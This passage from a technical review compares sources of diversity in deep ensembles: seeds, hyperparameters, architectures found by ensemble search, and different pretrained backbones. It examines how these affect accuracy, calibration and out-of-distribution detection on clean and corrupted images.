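| News topics (AG News), 8 | 7.55% → 7.55% | 0.232 → 0.232 | 0.020 → 0.020 |

The first number in each cell is for tuning on single networks and the second is for tuning on the ensemble. Tuning on the ensemble selected weaker weight decay in three of the four tasks, but the gains were modest and calibration got worse in one of the three. Both methods selected the same value in the fourth task. Early stopping showed the effect more consistently. Ensembles had lower error and NLL when all members stopped training at the best point for the ensemble, which was usually later than the best point for each member alone.

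On CIFAR-10, tuning on the ensemble improved NLL by 0.002, while the hyper-deep ensemble improved it by 0.001 with ResNet-20 and 0.010 with the Wide ResNet. Better tuning of a seed ensemble might match the smaller of these gains. It seems less likely to account for the gain of 0.046 on CIFAR-100, though Fredsgaard and Schmidt used different networks and did not test that dataset. Their experiment includes no ensembles with mixed hyperparameters, so it checks the seed-ensemble baseline but does not replicate the hyper-deep ensemble results. Tuning on the ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate setting requires training a whole ensemble.

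Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether the hyper-deep ensemble needs its retraining step. They compared the full procedure with a simpler one that trains the same number of networks, using a single search over 70 settings followed by one greedy selection. With five members, the two were equal on Fashion-MNIST to the precision reported. For LeNet on CIFAR-100, the full procedure reached 46.6% accuracy and the simple search 45.9%. They conclude that one can skip the retraining if the search is large enough. The simple search follows an architecture search by Zaidi and colleagues, in which the networks started from different random weights. If the 70 networks did too, the simple search already varied both seeds and hyperparameters.

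### Very little data

Greedy selection needs validation data, and with too little of it a hyper-deep ensemble can do far worse than a seed ensemble. *NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. Each method had to learn simple curves from eight noise-free points. The spread of five networks' predictions measured each ensemble's uncertainty.

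Over 500 runs on each of ten curves, the hyper-deep ensemble ranked last of five methods on every curve by both measures. Its median NLL was 0.59, compared with −1.75 for the seed ensemble, even after the researchers rescaled each method's uncertainty by the factor that worked best for it. (NLL can be negative in regression because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1.) The seed ensemble also did much better on functions with two inputs and on randomly generated functions.

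The hyper-deep ensemble used six of the eight points for training and two for choosing among 50 networks, which made the choice close to random. Heiss and colleagues also tried a version that then trains the chosen networks on all eight points. Its median NLL of 0.04 was better but still well behind, so the smaller training set is only part of the problem.

The seed ensemble also had an advantage it lacked in the image experiments. Heiss and colleagues knew the data had no noise, so they fixed its regularization at a suitably weak strength. The hyper-deep ensemble searched around that strength with almost no data to guide it, and also sampled dropout rates of up to 0.9, which are plainly unsuitable for fitting a curve exactly. This is a reason not to use hyper-deep ensembles on tiny datasets, but it hardly counts against them on CIFAR-100, where Wenzel and colleagues had 10,000 validation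 images for their small networks.

In another of their experiments, the two methods performed more similarly. The experiment used each method's uncertainty to choose where to evaluate a function in search of its maximum, with 72 evaluations in total. On functions with five inputs, the hyper-deep ensemble's best value fell short of the maximum by 7.1% on average and the seed ensemble's by 5.2%. The hyper-deep ensemble came closer to the maximum with ten inputs (9.3% short against 11.5%) and with 20 (13.7% against 17.1%).

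### Results on shifted images

Wenzel and colleagues tested their ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 at all five severities. Every kind of ensemble was more accurate than a single network, but the ensembles had similar mean accuracy. They claim better robustness only for a more efficient design, whose members share most of their weights, compared with an earlier version called BatchEnsemble. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble's members make nearly identical predictions. Wenzel and colleagues published the corruption results as plots without paired tests, which could hide a small advantage for the hyper-deep ensemble but not a large one.

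One possible reason is that the procedure selects members by their scores on clean validation images. These scores don't measure whether a setting helps with noise or blur, and selecting on them may even favour members whose differences matter only on clean images. Selecting on corrupted images, as Zaidi and colleagues did for architectures, might give a different result.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles were less confident on images from unknown classes, using AUROC and the false positive rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so higher is better. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that score above the confidence threshold when it is set so that 95% of familiar images score above it. As before, each cell lists the seed ensemble first.

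| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.912 → 0.915 | 48.2% → 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.972 → 0.967 | 18.5% → 23.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.816 → 0.822 | 76.2% → 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.796 → 0.787 | 79.2% → 78.7% |

The hyper-deep ensemble does slightly better than the seed ensemble when the unfamiliar images come from the other CIFAR dataset. On house numbers, its AUROC is lower with either training set, and it misses noticeably more of the images when trained on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence on house numbers is also higher, at 0.608 against 0.599 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.580 against 0.538 after training on CIFAR-100. Most of these differences are small and have no error ranges, but they give no reason to expect that adding hyperparameter diversity will make an ensemble less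 confident on unfamiliar images.

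## Does varying the architecture beat varying seeds or hyperparameters?

In one experiment, ensembles with varied architectures made clearly fewer errors on corrupted images than ensembles with varied seeds or hyperparameters. However, the experiment used other corrupted images to choose the members of the varied ensembles, which accounts for part of the gain. In a later comparison that seems to have used only clean images for selection, varying the architecture improved accuracy on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

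The main evidence comes from the 2020 study by Zaidi and colleagues, who adapted architecture search to the problem of building an ensemble.

### Searching for an ensemble

Neural architecture search automates the design of a network. A researcher defines a search space, the set of designs to consider. In many search spaces, each network is a stack of repeated cells, and the designs differ in their cell. A cell is a small graph in which each connection applies one operation, such as a convolution or pooling. Zaidi and colleagues used two such spaces. The DARTS space, named after an earlier search method, contains about 10¹⁸ architectures. NAS-Bench-201 contains only 15,625 and comes with the results of training each one from three seeds, so researchers don't have to train the networks themselves.

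An ordinary architecture search looks for one good network, but an ensemble needs several that work well together. Zaidi and colleagues therefore train a pool of candidates and use greedy selection to pick the ensemble with the lowest validation loss. Unlike the version in the previous section, theirs never picks the same network twice.

They build the pool in one of two ways. Random search draws architectures at random from the space and trains each one. Evolution concentrates on promising designs:

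1. **Start.** Train 50 random architectures, which form the first population.
2. **Choose parents.** Use greedy selection to find ten networks in the population that make a good ensemble, and pick one of the ten at random.
3. **Mutate.** Copy its architecture, make a small random change, such as replacing one convolution with pooling, and train the result.
4. **Replace.** Add the new network to the population and remove the oldest one.
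5. **Finish.** Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then select the final ensemble from every network trained along the way.

Step 2 is the main difference from ordinary evolutionary search, which uses the best single network from a random sample as the parent. Here a mediocre network can become a parent if it complements the others.

For tests on corrupted images, the final selection uses validation images with other types of corruption at the same severity. The evolutionary search also uses these images. Each time it selects parents, it randomly uses either the clean or the corrupted validation set.

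### Four kinds of diversity in one experiment

In an appendix, Zaidi and colleagues compare ensembles of ten networks that vary in different ways. The first three kinds all use the cell found by the DARTS method. The first varies only the seed, the second also draws each network's learning rate and weight decay at random, and the third varies the networks' width (five options) and depth (three options). The ensembles in the last two rows of the table vary the cell itself. All figures are classification errors in per cent.

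| What varies | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, severity 3 | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 3 | CIFAR-100, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 8.2 | 25.9 | 43.3 | 28.8 | 54.0 | 68.4 |
| Hyperparameters | 8.1 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 28.1 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Width and depth | 8.0 | 24.1 | 42.1 | 28.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 |
| Cells, random search | 8.0 | 22.5 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 48.9 | 61.3 |
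| Cells, evolution | 7.7 | 21.5 | 34.9 | 28.4 | 48.5 | 60.7 |

The five ensembles perform similarly on clean images. The best and worst differ by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, where varying hyperparameters does best. At severity 5 the gaps grow to 8.4 and 7.7 points, and both ensembles with varied cells beat all the others, which the results on clean images give little reason to expect.

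Changing a network's size helps much less than changing its cell. At corruption severity 5, varying width and depth lowers error by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 relative to varying seeds alone. Varying hyperparameters lowers it by 2.5 and 1.2 points. Wenzel and colleagues saw no clear gain from hyperparameters on corrupted images, but they selected ensemble members using clean images and did not vary the learning rate.

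The table has no error ranges, so small differences may be noise. Evolution's 34.9% in particular looks like luck, because evolution beats random search by 3.2 points in the table but by only 0.6 points in the study's main experiments, which average at least five runs.

The CIFAR networks were also small, and Zaidi and colleagues trained them without data augmentation, which can strongly affect how a network handles corruption. Even so, their seed ensemble is not unusually weak under heavy corruption. For comparison, a seed ensemble of ResNet-18 networks in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* has a 42.5% error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5.

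### How much comes from selecting on corrupted images?

The seed ensemble in that table is at a disadvantage because it consists of ten new copies of a published architecture, while the ten members of every other ensemble were selected from a pool based on their performance on corrupted validation images.

This doesn't explain why varying cells beats varying hyperparameters, since the members of both ensembles are selected on the same kind of data. But the hyperparameter pool contains only the DARTS cell. If some cells are much more robust to noise than others, they can be selected only from a pool with many cells. The resulting ensemble could then do well because its members are individually robust, not because they differ.

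Another baseline in the study helps to separate the two effects. It is an ensemble of new seeds of the single architecture with the lowest loss on corrupted validation images. The next table shows it in the middle column, between a seed ensemble whose architecture was chosen on clean images and an ensemble of varied architectures found by random search. On NAS-Bench-201, the first column uses the architecture with the lowest validation loss in the whole space, and ensembles have three members. In the DARTS space, it uses the DARTS architecture, and ensembles have ten members. The figures are errors in per cent.

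| Search space and dataset | Severity | One architecture, chosen on clean images | One architecture, chosen on corrupted images | Varied architectures, chosen on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.0 |
| | 5 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 59.7 |
| DARTS, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 23.2 |
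| | 5 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 38.0 |
| DARTS, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 49.8 |
| | 5 | 68.5 | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| DARTS, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| | 5 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 69.9 |

Subtracting neighbouring columns in Zaidi and colleagues' results gives a rough split of the gain between choosing a better architecture and varying it, though they do not calculate this themselves. On NAS-Bench-201 and CIFAR-10 at severity 5, choosing one architecture on corrupted images lowers the ensemble's error by 9.2 points, and varying the architecture lowers it by another 4.6. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from choosing a better architecture. At severity 3, choosing one architecture on corrupted images instead raises error by 1.2 points, and varying the architecture then lowers it by 6.3.

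The other rows show a similar pattern. At severity 5, the choice of architecture contributes more than variation in four of the five cases. At severity 3, variation contributes more in four cases and the same in the fifth. The reason is unclear. The large first step on NAS-Bench-201 at severity 5 may depend on very few networks. Its reported error range is ±0.0, which suggests that every repeat of the search picked the same architecture.

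The ensemble with varied architectures has the lowest error in all ten rows, so varying the architecture seems to help beyond the effect of the selection data. The gain differs a lot between datasets. At severity 5, it is 4.6 and 4.8 points on NAS-Bench-201, 3.1 and 1.9 on the two CIFAR datasets in the DARTS space, and only 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the largest images. The 1.9-point gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because the figure for one architecture chosen on corrupted images has an error range of ±3.2 points.

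The gain from varying the architecture is smaller and less reliable on clean images. On NAS-Bench-201, an ensemble of three seeds of the best architecture has an error of 7.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.7% for an ensemble of varied architectures. On CIFAR-100, however, the error of the varied ensemble is 3.1 points lower.

#### Greedy selection over seeds

The varied ensembles in the table also benefit from having their members chosen from a large pool. To measure this benefit, Zaidi and colleagues trained one architecture with 200 different seeds on Tiny ImageNet and used greedy selection to choose the ensemble from the resulting networks.

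Selecting among seeds helped, but not enough to match varied architectures. The strongest seed ensemble used 200 networks to find its architecture and drew its members from a pool of 200 more. With 400 networks each, random search and evolution both did better. With 200, evolution still did better and random search was competitive. Varied architectures also did better at severity 5, and a comparable test on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. This is the study's best evidence that varying the architecture itself helps, though the differences on Tiny ImageNet are small.

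#### Evolution on clean images

Zaidi and colleagues also ran evolution using only clean validation images, but selected the final ensemble on corrupted ones. Under shift, this version did worse than ordinary evolution and random search, but better than the seed ensembles. Evolving on clean images therefore seems to fill the pool with networks that suit them, leaving fewer robust networks to choose from.

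This control removes corrupted images from only one of the two places where the method uses them. None of the study's experiments on corrupted images also removes them from the final selection, so the study cannot show whether varied architectures help against an unanticipated shift.

Selection does not require many corrupted images, however. Zaidi and colleagues tried validation sets with as few as ten images and found that using a tenth of the usual number gave almost the same loss. They attribute this to the networks already being trained, which leaves only the choice of which ones to include. Someone who can collect a few labelled examples of a likely shift could therefore use this method, provided the examples resemble the shift that actually occurs.

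### Do different architectures disagree more?

Zaidi and colleagues argue that varied architectures work because they make an ensemble more diverse. They trained each of five random architectures from 20 seeds and plotted the similarity of the networks' predictions in two dimensions. Networks with the same architecture formed clusters, much as snapshots from one training run did in Fort and colleagues' experiments. Architectures that differed by a single mutation also clustered together, so a small change to a cell has a limited effect on the network's predictions.

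In one comparison of 30-member ensembles, disagreement divided by the error rate was 0.946 with varied architectures and 0.767 with seeds alone. But the size of this gap depends heavily on which architecture the seed ensemble uses. These are the figures for ten-member ensembles on clean CIFAR-10, where AmoebaNet is another published architecture:

| Ensemble | Disagreement | Average member NLL | Ensemble error |
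|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds of the best architecture from random search | 0.823 | 0.438 | 10.8% |
| Seeds of DARTS | 0.932 | 0.513 | 10.0% |
| Seeds of AmoebaNet | 0.947 | 0.552 | 9.7% |
| Varied, random search | 0.948 | 0.485 | 9.4% |
| Varied, evolution | 0.943 | 0.493 | 9.4% |

Ten seeds of AmoebaNet disagree as much as ten different architectures. The ensemble of different architectures still has a lower error, and the visible difference is that its members are better. The architecture in the first row has the best members of all five ensembles, but they disagree least and make the worst ensemble. Varying the architecture is therefore one way to combine strong members with high disagreement, but not the only way to get high disagreement. One could also look for a single architecture whose seeds form a good ensemble, instead of the one that performs best alone.

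The study's other measure of diversity, the loss from using whichever member does best on each image, does favour varied architectures. On clean CIFAR-10 this loss is 0.086 for random search, 0.103 for AmoebaNet seeds and 0.093 for DARTS seeds. But it also falls when the members are better, so it doesn't measure diversity alone.

*Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared varied architectures with varied seeds using much stronger networks, trained for 600 epochs with augmentation. On clean images, the advantage of varied architectures almost vanished. An ensemble of three DARTS networks trained from different seeds had an error of 2.42% on CIFAR-10 and 14.56% on CIFAR-100. Three architectures chosen by random search had errors of 2.50% and 15.24%, and the paper's own search method reached 2.36% and 14.55%.

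In the paper's CIFAR-100 results, the architectures from random search disagreed on 14.1% of images, compared with 12.5% for the DARTS seeds. Averaging therefore helped them more, lowering error by 1.96 points instead of 1.62. But their average member had an error of 17.2%, compared with 16.2% for the DARTS seeds, which outweighed the benefit. This was a weak version of random search, with a pool of only 50 networks, and a bigger pool would probably have contained better members.

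Shu and colleagues tested their ensemble against adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to fool a network, but did not report results on corrupted images. The attacker had access to one member, and the whole ensemble then classified the altered images. Under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, their ensemble classified 57.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the ensemble of DARTS seeds 49.7%. The attacked members alone scored 37.6% and 30.0%. Ensembling added almost the same amount to each, 19.6 and 19.7 points, so the better result seems to come from architectures that are individually harder to fool. An attack aimed at one network is very different from fog or blur, but the same explanation fits part of the gain on NAS-Bench-201.

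### Selecting without shifted data

In *Unified Probabilistic Neural Architecture and Weight Ensembling Improves Model Robustness*, Premchandar, Jantre and colleagues (2022) compared ten-member ensembles that vary the weights, the architecture or both, using the NAS-Bench-201 search space. They report results on corrupted CIFAR-10 across all five severities and do not describe using corrupted images for selection.

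| What varies | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 94.36% | 72.61% | 1.608 | 0.216 |
| Weights | 94.37% | 74.91% | 1.178 | 0.159 |
| Architecture | 95.09% | 74.66% | 1.111 | 0.155 |
| Both | 95.22% | 75.04% | 1.110 | 0.151 |

Varying the architecture instead of the weights raised accuracy by 0.7 points on clean images but lowered it by 0.25 points on corrupted ones. Premchandar and colleagues conclude that architecture samples improve both accuracy and robustness over the weight ensemble, but their figures don't support this for accuracy on corrupted images. NLL and calibration on corrupted images did improve slightly. Varying both architecture and weights gave the best result on every score, although its lead on corrupted images was small.

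This is almost the reverse of what Zaidi and colleagues found, where varied cells barely mattered on clean images and helped a great deal on corrupted ones. The different selection data could explain this, but the studies differ in other ways too. Premchandar and colleagues collected weights with a noisy training method that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, rather than training a separate network from scratch for each set, so their weight ensemble is not quite a seed ensemble. The table also has no error ranges, which matters when the gap is a quarter of a point.

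Hamid, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search*, object that it is unrealistic to expect validation data from the shifted distribution. They ran Zaidi and colleagues' evolutionary method with only clean validation images and tested the ensembles on corrupted CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10 at severity 3, ensembles of three members reached 73.16% accuracy and ensembles of ten reached 73.23%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 49.18% and 49.29%.

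Extra members added almost nothing, probably because every architecture in the search space was a subnetwork of one large trained network. The members therefore shared weights and may have made nearly the same mistakes. This suggests that varying the architecture is not enough for useful diversity if the networks aren't trained separately. It doesn't show that varying seeds would have worked better, because the experiment had no seed ensemble for comparison.

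Hamid and colleagues' method, which picks candidates differently and weights members unequally in the average, improved calibration more than accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at severity 3, its ten-member ensembles had an ECE of 0.163, compared with 0.227 for evolution, while accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Zaidi and colleagues had found that weighting the members made hardly any difference, but their members were trained separately and the best weights were close to equal.

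Outside image classification, Egele, Lusch and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDEUQ*, tested whether varying architecture and hyperparameters together helps an ensemble recognize unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on noisy points from two separate stretches of a sine curve, then examined predictions in the gap between the stretches and beyond both ends, where the members should disagree more because they have no data. For each kind of variation, they trained 500 networks and greedily selected five.

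Ensembles that varied only the seed gave poor uncertainty estimates away from the data. Varying only the architecture or only the hyperparameters also gave poor estimates in the gap between data points, while varying both made disagreement between members grow with distance from the data. Egele and colleagues judged this from plots of a single simple curve. They suggest the task was so easy that different seeds produced similar networks, which makes it an unfavourable test for seed ensembles.

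Their method had the best NLL of all six methods on eight of ten standard regression datasets, and did not beat the seed ensemble on the other two. But these tests involved no distribution shift, and the seed ensemble's results came from an earlier paper that used a fixed architecture, so a better architecture alone could account for much of the improvement.

### Cost and larger networks

Ensemble search takes a lot of compute because it has to train the pool. On the CIFAR datasets, Zaidi and colleagues trained 400 networks at about 40 minutes each, or 267 GPU hours. Training ten seeds of a known architecture would take about seven GPU hours. Ensemble search compares better if that architecture also has to be found. By their count, the search that produced AmoebaNet trained 25,200 networks.

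Shu and colleagues reduce this computation by training one supernet, a large network that contains every architecture in the search space. Each training step updates the weights of one randomly chosen architecture. They then use the shared weights to estimate how well different groups of architectures would perform together, and train only the chosen group from scratch. The search takes about five GPU hours. *SQUAD* (January 2026), a study of ensembles whose members can stop computing early, still described this method as an efficient way to find good candidates.

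But the estimates from shared weights are rough. In a check with ten architectures, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.65 for single networks, 0.33 for ensembles of three and −0.12 for ensembles of seven. When Zaidi and colleagues tried building their pool from networks with shared weights, the ensembles did worse than those from ordinary random search or evolution, even after they retrained the selected members from scratch.

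There is much less evidence for large networks. Zaidi and colleagues repeated their CIFAR experiments with networks of about three million parameters, still small by current standards. Varied architectures tended to match or beat the baselines, but the team ran too few repeats to draw a firm conclusion. The Zaidi, Premchandar and Hamid groups all relied on synthetic corruptions to test shift in images, so their results may not apply to new domains or newly collected photographs.

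In a more recent test on full-size ImageNet, varying the structure did not beat varying the seed. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) creates members by removing different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different patches of an image. On ImageNet-C, a seed ensemble had the best average accuracy, 57.1%, but the pruned ensemble came close and had very similar Brier scores. The pruning was meant to save computation, and removing heads is a milder change than redesigning a cell, so more varied architectures could still help.

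Repeating Zaidi and colleagues' experiment with large modern networks would take a great deal of compute. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that even ordinary seed ensembles are often impractical for large pretrained models, and that most people now download such a model and fine-tune it. Downloading several models with different architectures avoids training a pool from scratch, but those models usually differ in their training data and objectives as well.

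## What do different pretrained backbones add?

On ordinary test images, combining networks pretrained on very different data improves accuracy far more than varying the seed, the hyperparameters or the architecture. There is less evidence about shifted images. In the most direct comparison, ensembles with varied pretraining were about two percentage points more accurate on shifted images than ensembles with varied hyperparameters. Ensembles built from large collections of backbones sometimes gain more, but much of the gain comes from having a better backbone in the collection.

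### One ResNet-50 and its partners

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues averaged one ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate on ImageNet) with one other model at a time. The table lists some of these partners. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. In zero-shot use, such a model classifies an image by comparing it with the written class names, so it needs no ImageNet labels.

| Partner | Main difference from ResNet-50 | Partner's accuracy | Error inconsistency | Ensemble accuracy |
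|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, label smoothing 0.2 | Hyperparameters | 76.2% | 9.1% | 77.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Architecture and data | 77.9% | 12.5% | 79.7% |
| Small CLIP, last layer trained on ImageNet | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
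| Large CLIP, zero-shot | Objective and data | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

ALIGN is a point worse than ResNet-50 on its own, yet the pair is almost seven points better than either.

Error inconsistency generally rises as the difference between models moves from seeds to hyperparameters, architectures, objectives and data, but individual models don't always follow this order. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet (ViT-B/16) makes more distinctive errors than SimCLR or a smaller transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The smaller transformer is more accurate, which leaves it fewer errors to differ on. Still, extra data of a similar kind doesn't seem to make a backbone very different. The models with clearly distinctive errors were trained on images with text.

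Training on the same labels may also make backbones more alike. The small CLIP, whose last layer was trained on ImageNet labels, has an error inconsistency of 16.9%, compared with 21.4% for the zero-shot CLIP at similar accuracy. The two models also differ in size, so this is only weak evidence. But people usually train a backbone on the labels of their new task, so their gains will probably be smaller than ALIGN's.

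### When disagreement turns into accuracy

One can calculate how much accuracy a pair gains from its disagreements. Suppose two members both have accuracy a, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the images. Both are then right on a − d/2. If the ensemble follows the correct member on a share c of the disputed images, its accuracy is

a − d/2 + cd = a + (c − ½)d

This ignores the rare images that the ensemble gets right although both members are wrong. If c is 0.5, the pair is no more accurate than its members, however much they disagree. For the two 90% members described earlier, with d = 8%, the ensemble's accuracy is 90.8% if c is 0.6.

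Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call c the conversion rate, and found that it rises as the members become more different. The rate, calculated from their accuracy figures, is about 0.61 for two models trained from different seeds and 0.82 for ResNet-50 with ALIGN. At the seed pair's rate, the ALIGN pair would reach only 78.6% accuracy. So roughly a third of the ALIGN pair's gain over its members' average comes from having more disputed images, and two-thirds from classifying a larger share of them correctly.

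The conversion rate depends on confidence. When two seeds dispute an image, neither tends to be much more confident than the other. When ResNet-50 and the small CLIP dispute one, the model that is right is often clearly more confident. (Getting the most from an ensemble required temperature scaling first.)

CLIP also does better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, which may reflect how people collected the two training sets. EfficientNet specializes too, but the pattern is less clear. An ensemble that relied more on CLIP for objects and more on ResNet-50 for nature corrected fewer than 15 extra images out of 50,000, so plain averaging had already captured nearly all the benefit.

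The backbones' internal features also differ. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of two networks, kept the most diverse ones, and trained a linear classifier on them. To reach 76% accuracy, the classifier needed about 2,300 features when the networks differed in random seed, about 1,400 when they differed in architecture, and 512 when they differed in training data.

Combining a strong backbone with a weaker one can improve accuracy if the two are different enough. BiT, pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, is 82.9% accurate on ImageNet. Ensembling it only with models that are at most 77.4% accurate raised accuracy to 86.7%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues chose these models greedily by accuracy and don't mention using separate images to choose them, so the 86.7% may be slightly optimistic.

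Averaging a strong model with a much weaker one can give lower accuracy than using the strong model alone. Averaging a 90.2% model with ResNet-50 gave 89.0%, and accuracy also fell when ResNet-50 was averaged with each of two other models above 88%. ResNet-50 was less accurate than all three models by about 12 points or more.

All of these tests use ordinary ImageNet images. They show that different pretraining produces useful diversity, but not whether the diversity survives a shift.

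### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compares sources of diversity in pretrained networks and includes a test under shift. Its main experiment covers 19 tasks with only 1,000 labelled images each. Some tasks use everyday photographs, others use specialized images such as medical and satellite pictures, and others involve predicting the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains.

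The networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on JFT. For each task and each kind of diversity, Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned about 60 networks and greedily selected up to 15. They varied the pretraining in two ways:

- **Pretraining seed.** They pretrained 15 "generalists" on all of JFT, each from different random weights.
- **Pretraining data.** They made 244 "experts", each specialized in one branch of JFT's hierarchy of classes. For every task they kept the 15 experts that looked most suitable.

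To judge an expert's suitability without fine-tuning it, they checked how often an image had the same label as the training image nearest to it in the expert's feature space. The table gives average accuracy.

| What varies | All 19 tasks | Everyday photographs | Specialized images | Scene structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 70.6% | 77.8% | 83.6% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% | 78.5% | 85.9% | 66.2% |
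| Fine-tuning hyperparameters | 75.6% | 80.1% | 85.6% | 66.6% |
| Pretraining seed | 76.5% | 81.3% | 86.2% | 67.7% |
| Pretraining data | 76.4% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 66.8% |

Ensembling itself gives the largest improvement, as usual. Varying the pretraining adds about a point over varying the fine-tuning hyperparameters. Surprisingly, ensembles of backbones pretrained on different data (experts) do almost exactly as well overall as ensembles of backbones pretrained from different random weights (generalists). Experts do better on everyday photographs, which resemble much of JFT, while generalists do better on the other two groups.

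This comparison probably understates the effect that different data can have. Most of the experts started from the same generalist model and trained for two more passes over their own branch, so they had a lot in common. Experts trained from scratch on one branch would differ more, but they generally performed slightly worse. ResNet-50 and ALIGN, by contrast, have different data, objectives and starting weights.

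Differences between experts were not enough on their own either. When Mustafa and colleagues picked experts at random instead of by suitability, accuracy fell in all three groups of tasks, especially on everyday photographs.

They also tested whether mixing networks of different depths helps. Ensembles that combined 18-, 34- and 50-layer experts reached 76.8%, slightly more than ensembles of 50-layer experts alone. But ensembles of 101-layer experts alone reached 77.6%, and so did ensembles chosen from a pool of over 2,000 experts that covered all four depths and two pretraining datasets. Once the larger networks were available, mixing sizes and datasets added nothing on average. These were all ResNets, though, so mixing more varied architectures could still help.

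#### The same comparison under shift

In these 19 tasks, the training and test images come from the same source. To test performance under shift, Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned the experts on ImageNet and compared them with a hyperparameter ensemble built from one generalist. The shifted test sets included ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, photographs taken from unusual viewpoints, and video frames.

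The expert ensemble was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On the shifted sets it was 2.2 points more accurate on average, and more accurate on all but one. Greedy selection used only ordinary ImageNet images, whereas Zaidi and colleagues' large gains from varied architectures depended on selecting with corrupted images. This result is therefore better evidence that diversity can help against an unanticipated shift.

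It is less clear whether different pretraining data caused the gain. The hyperparameter ensemble started from one pretrained network and the expert ensemble from several, so having several starting points might be enough to explain the gain. Generalists pretrained from different seeds had matched the experts on the 19 tasks, but Mustafa and colleagues did not include them in the shift test. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the experts were better calibrated.

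### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Two studies tested backbone diversity on inputs outside the known classes. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained networks to recognize 26 common skin conditions and to flag rare ones. Training included 68 rare conditions as examples of what to flag, and the test set contained 65 new ones.

All 40 networks had the same architecture, a wide 101-layer ResNet. They differed in pretraining (four kinds), loss function (two) and seed (five). Two kinds of pretraining used labelled everyday photographs, from ImageNet or JFT. The other two, SimCLR and a variant called MICLe, used unlabelled skin photographs.

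Roy and colleagues measured how often each pair of networks disagreed and grouped similar networks together. The largest split was between networks pretrained on everyday photographs and those pretrained on skin photographs. The loss function made the next largest difference, and the seed made the least. The seed could have only a limited effect because it changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layers.

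Architecture can't explain these differences because it never varied. But pretraining on skin photographs changed both the images and the training objective, so their effects can't be separated. ImageNet and JFT fell on the same side of the split even though JFT is far larger. This fits the ImageNet-21k result above, where more photographs of a similar kind did not make a network especially different.

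Mixing pretrained backbones gave a modest gain. A single JFT-pretrained network, trained with the better of the two loss functions, separated common from unseen conditions with an AUROC of 0.794. An ensemble of five seeds of this network reached 0.816, and a mixed ensemble of three JFT networks and two MICLe networks reached 0.830. The mixed ensemble was also slightly more accurate on the common conditions, at 76.3% compared with 75.6% for the five seeds.

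Roy and colleagues chose the five members of the mixed ensemble greedily from all 40 networks, using a validation set that contained other rare conditions. They did not select the members of the seed ensemble this way, so some of the difference of 0.014 may come from selection. The difference also has no error range.

#### Letting each backbone raise the alarm

*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard statistical procedure to combine p-values from several pretrained networks, instead of averaging the networks' predictions. For each network, the p-value is the share of training images that look at least as unusual as the new image. With seven networks and a 5% limit on false alarms, the method flags an image as out-of-distribution if at least one p-value is below about 0.7%, at least two are below 1.4%, and so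 on up to all seven below 5%.

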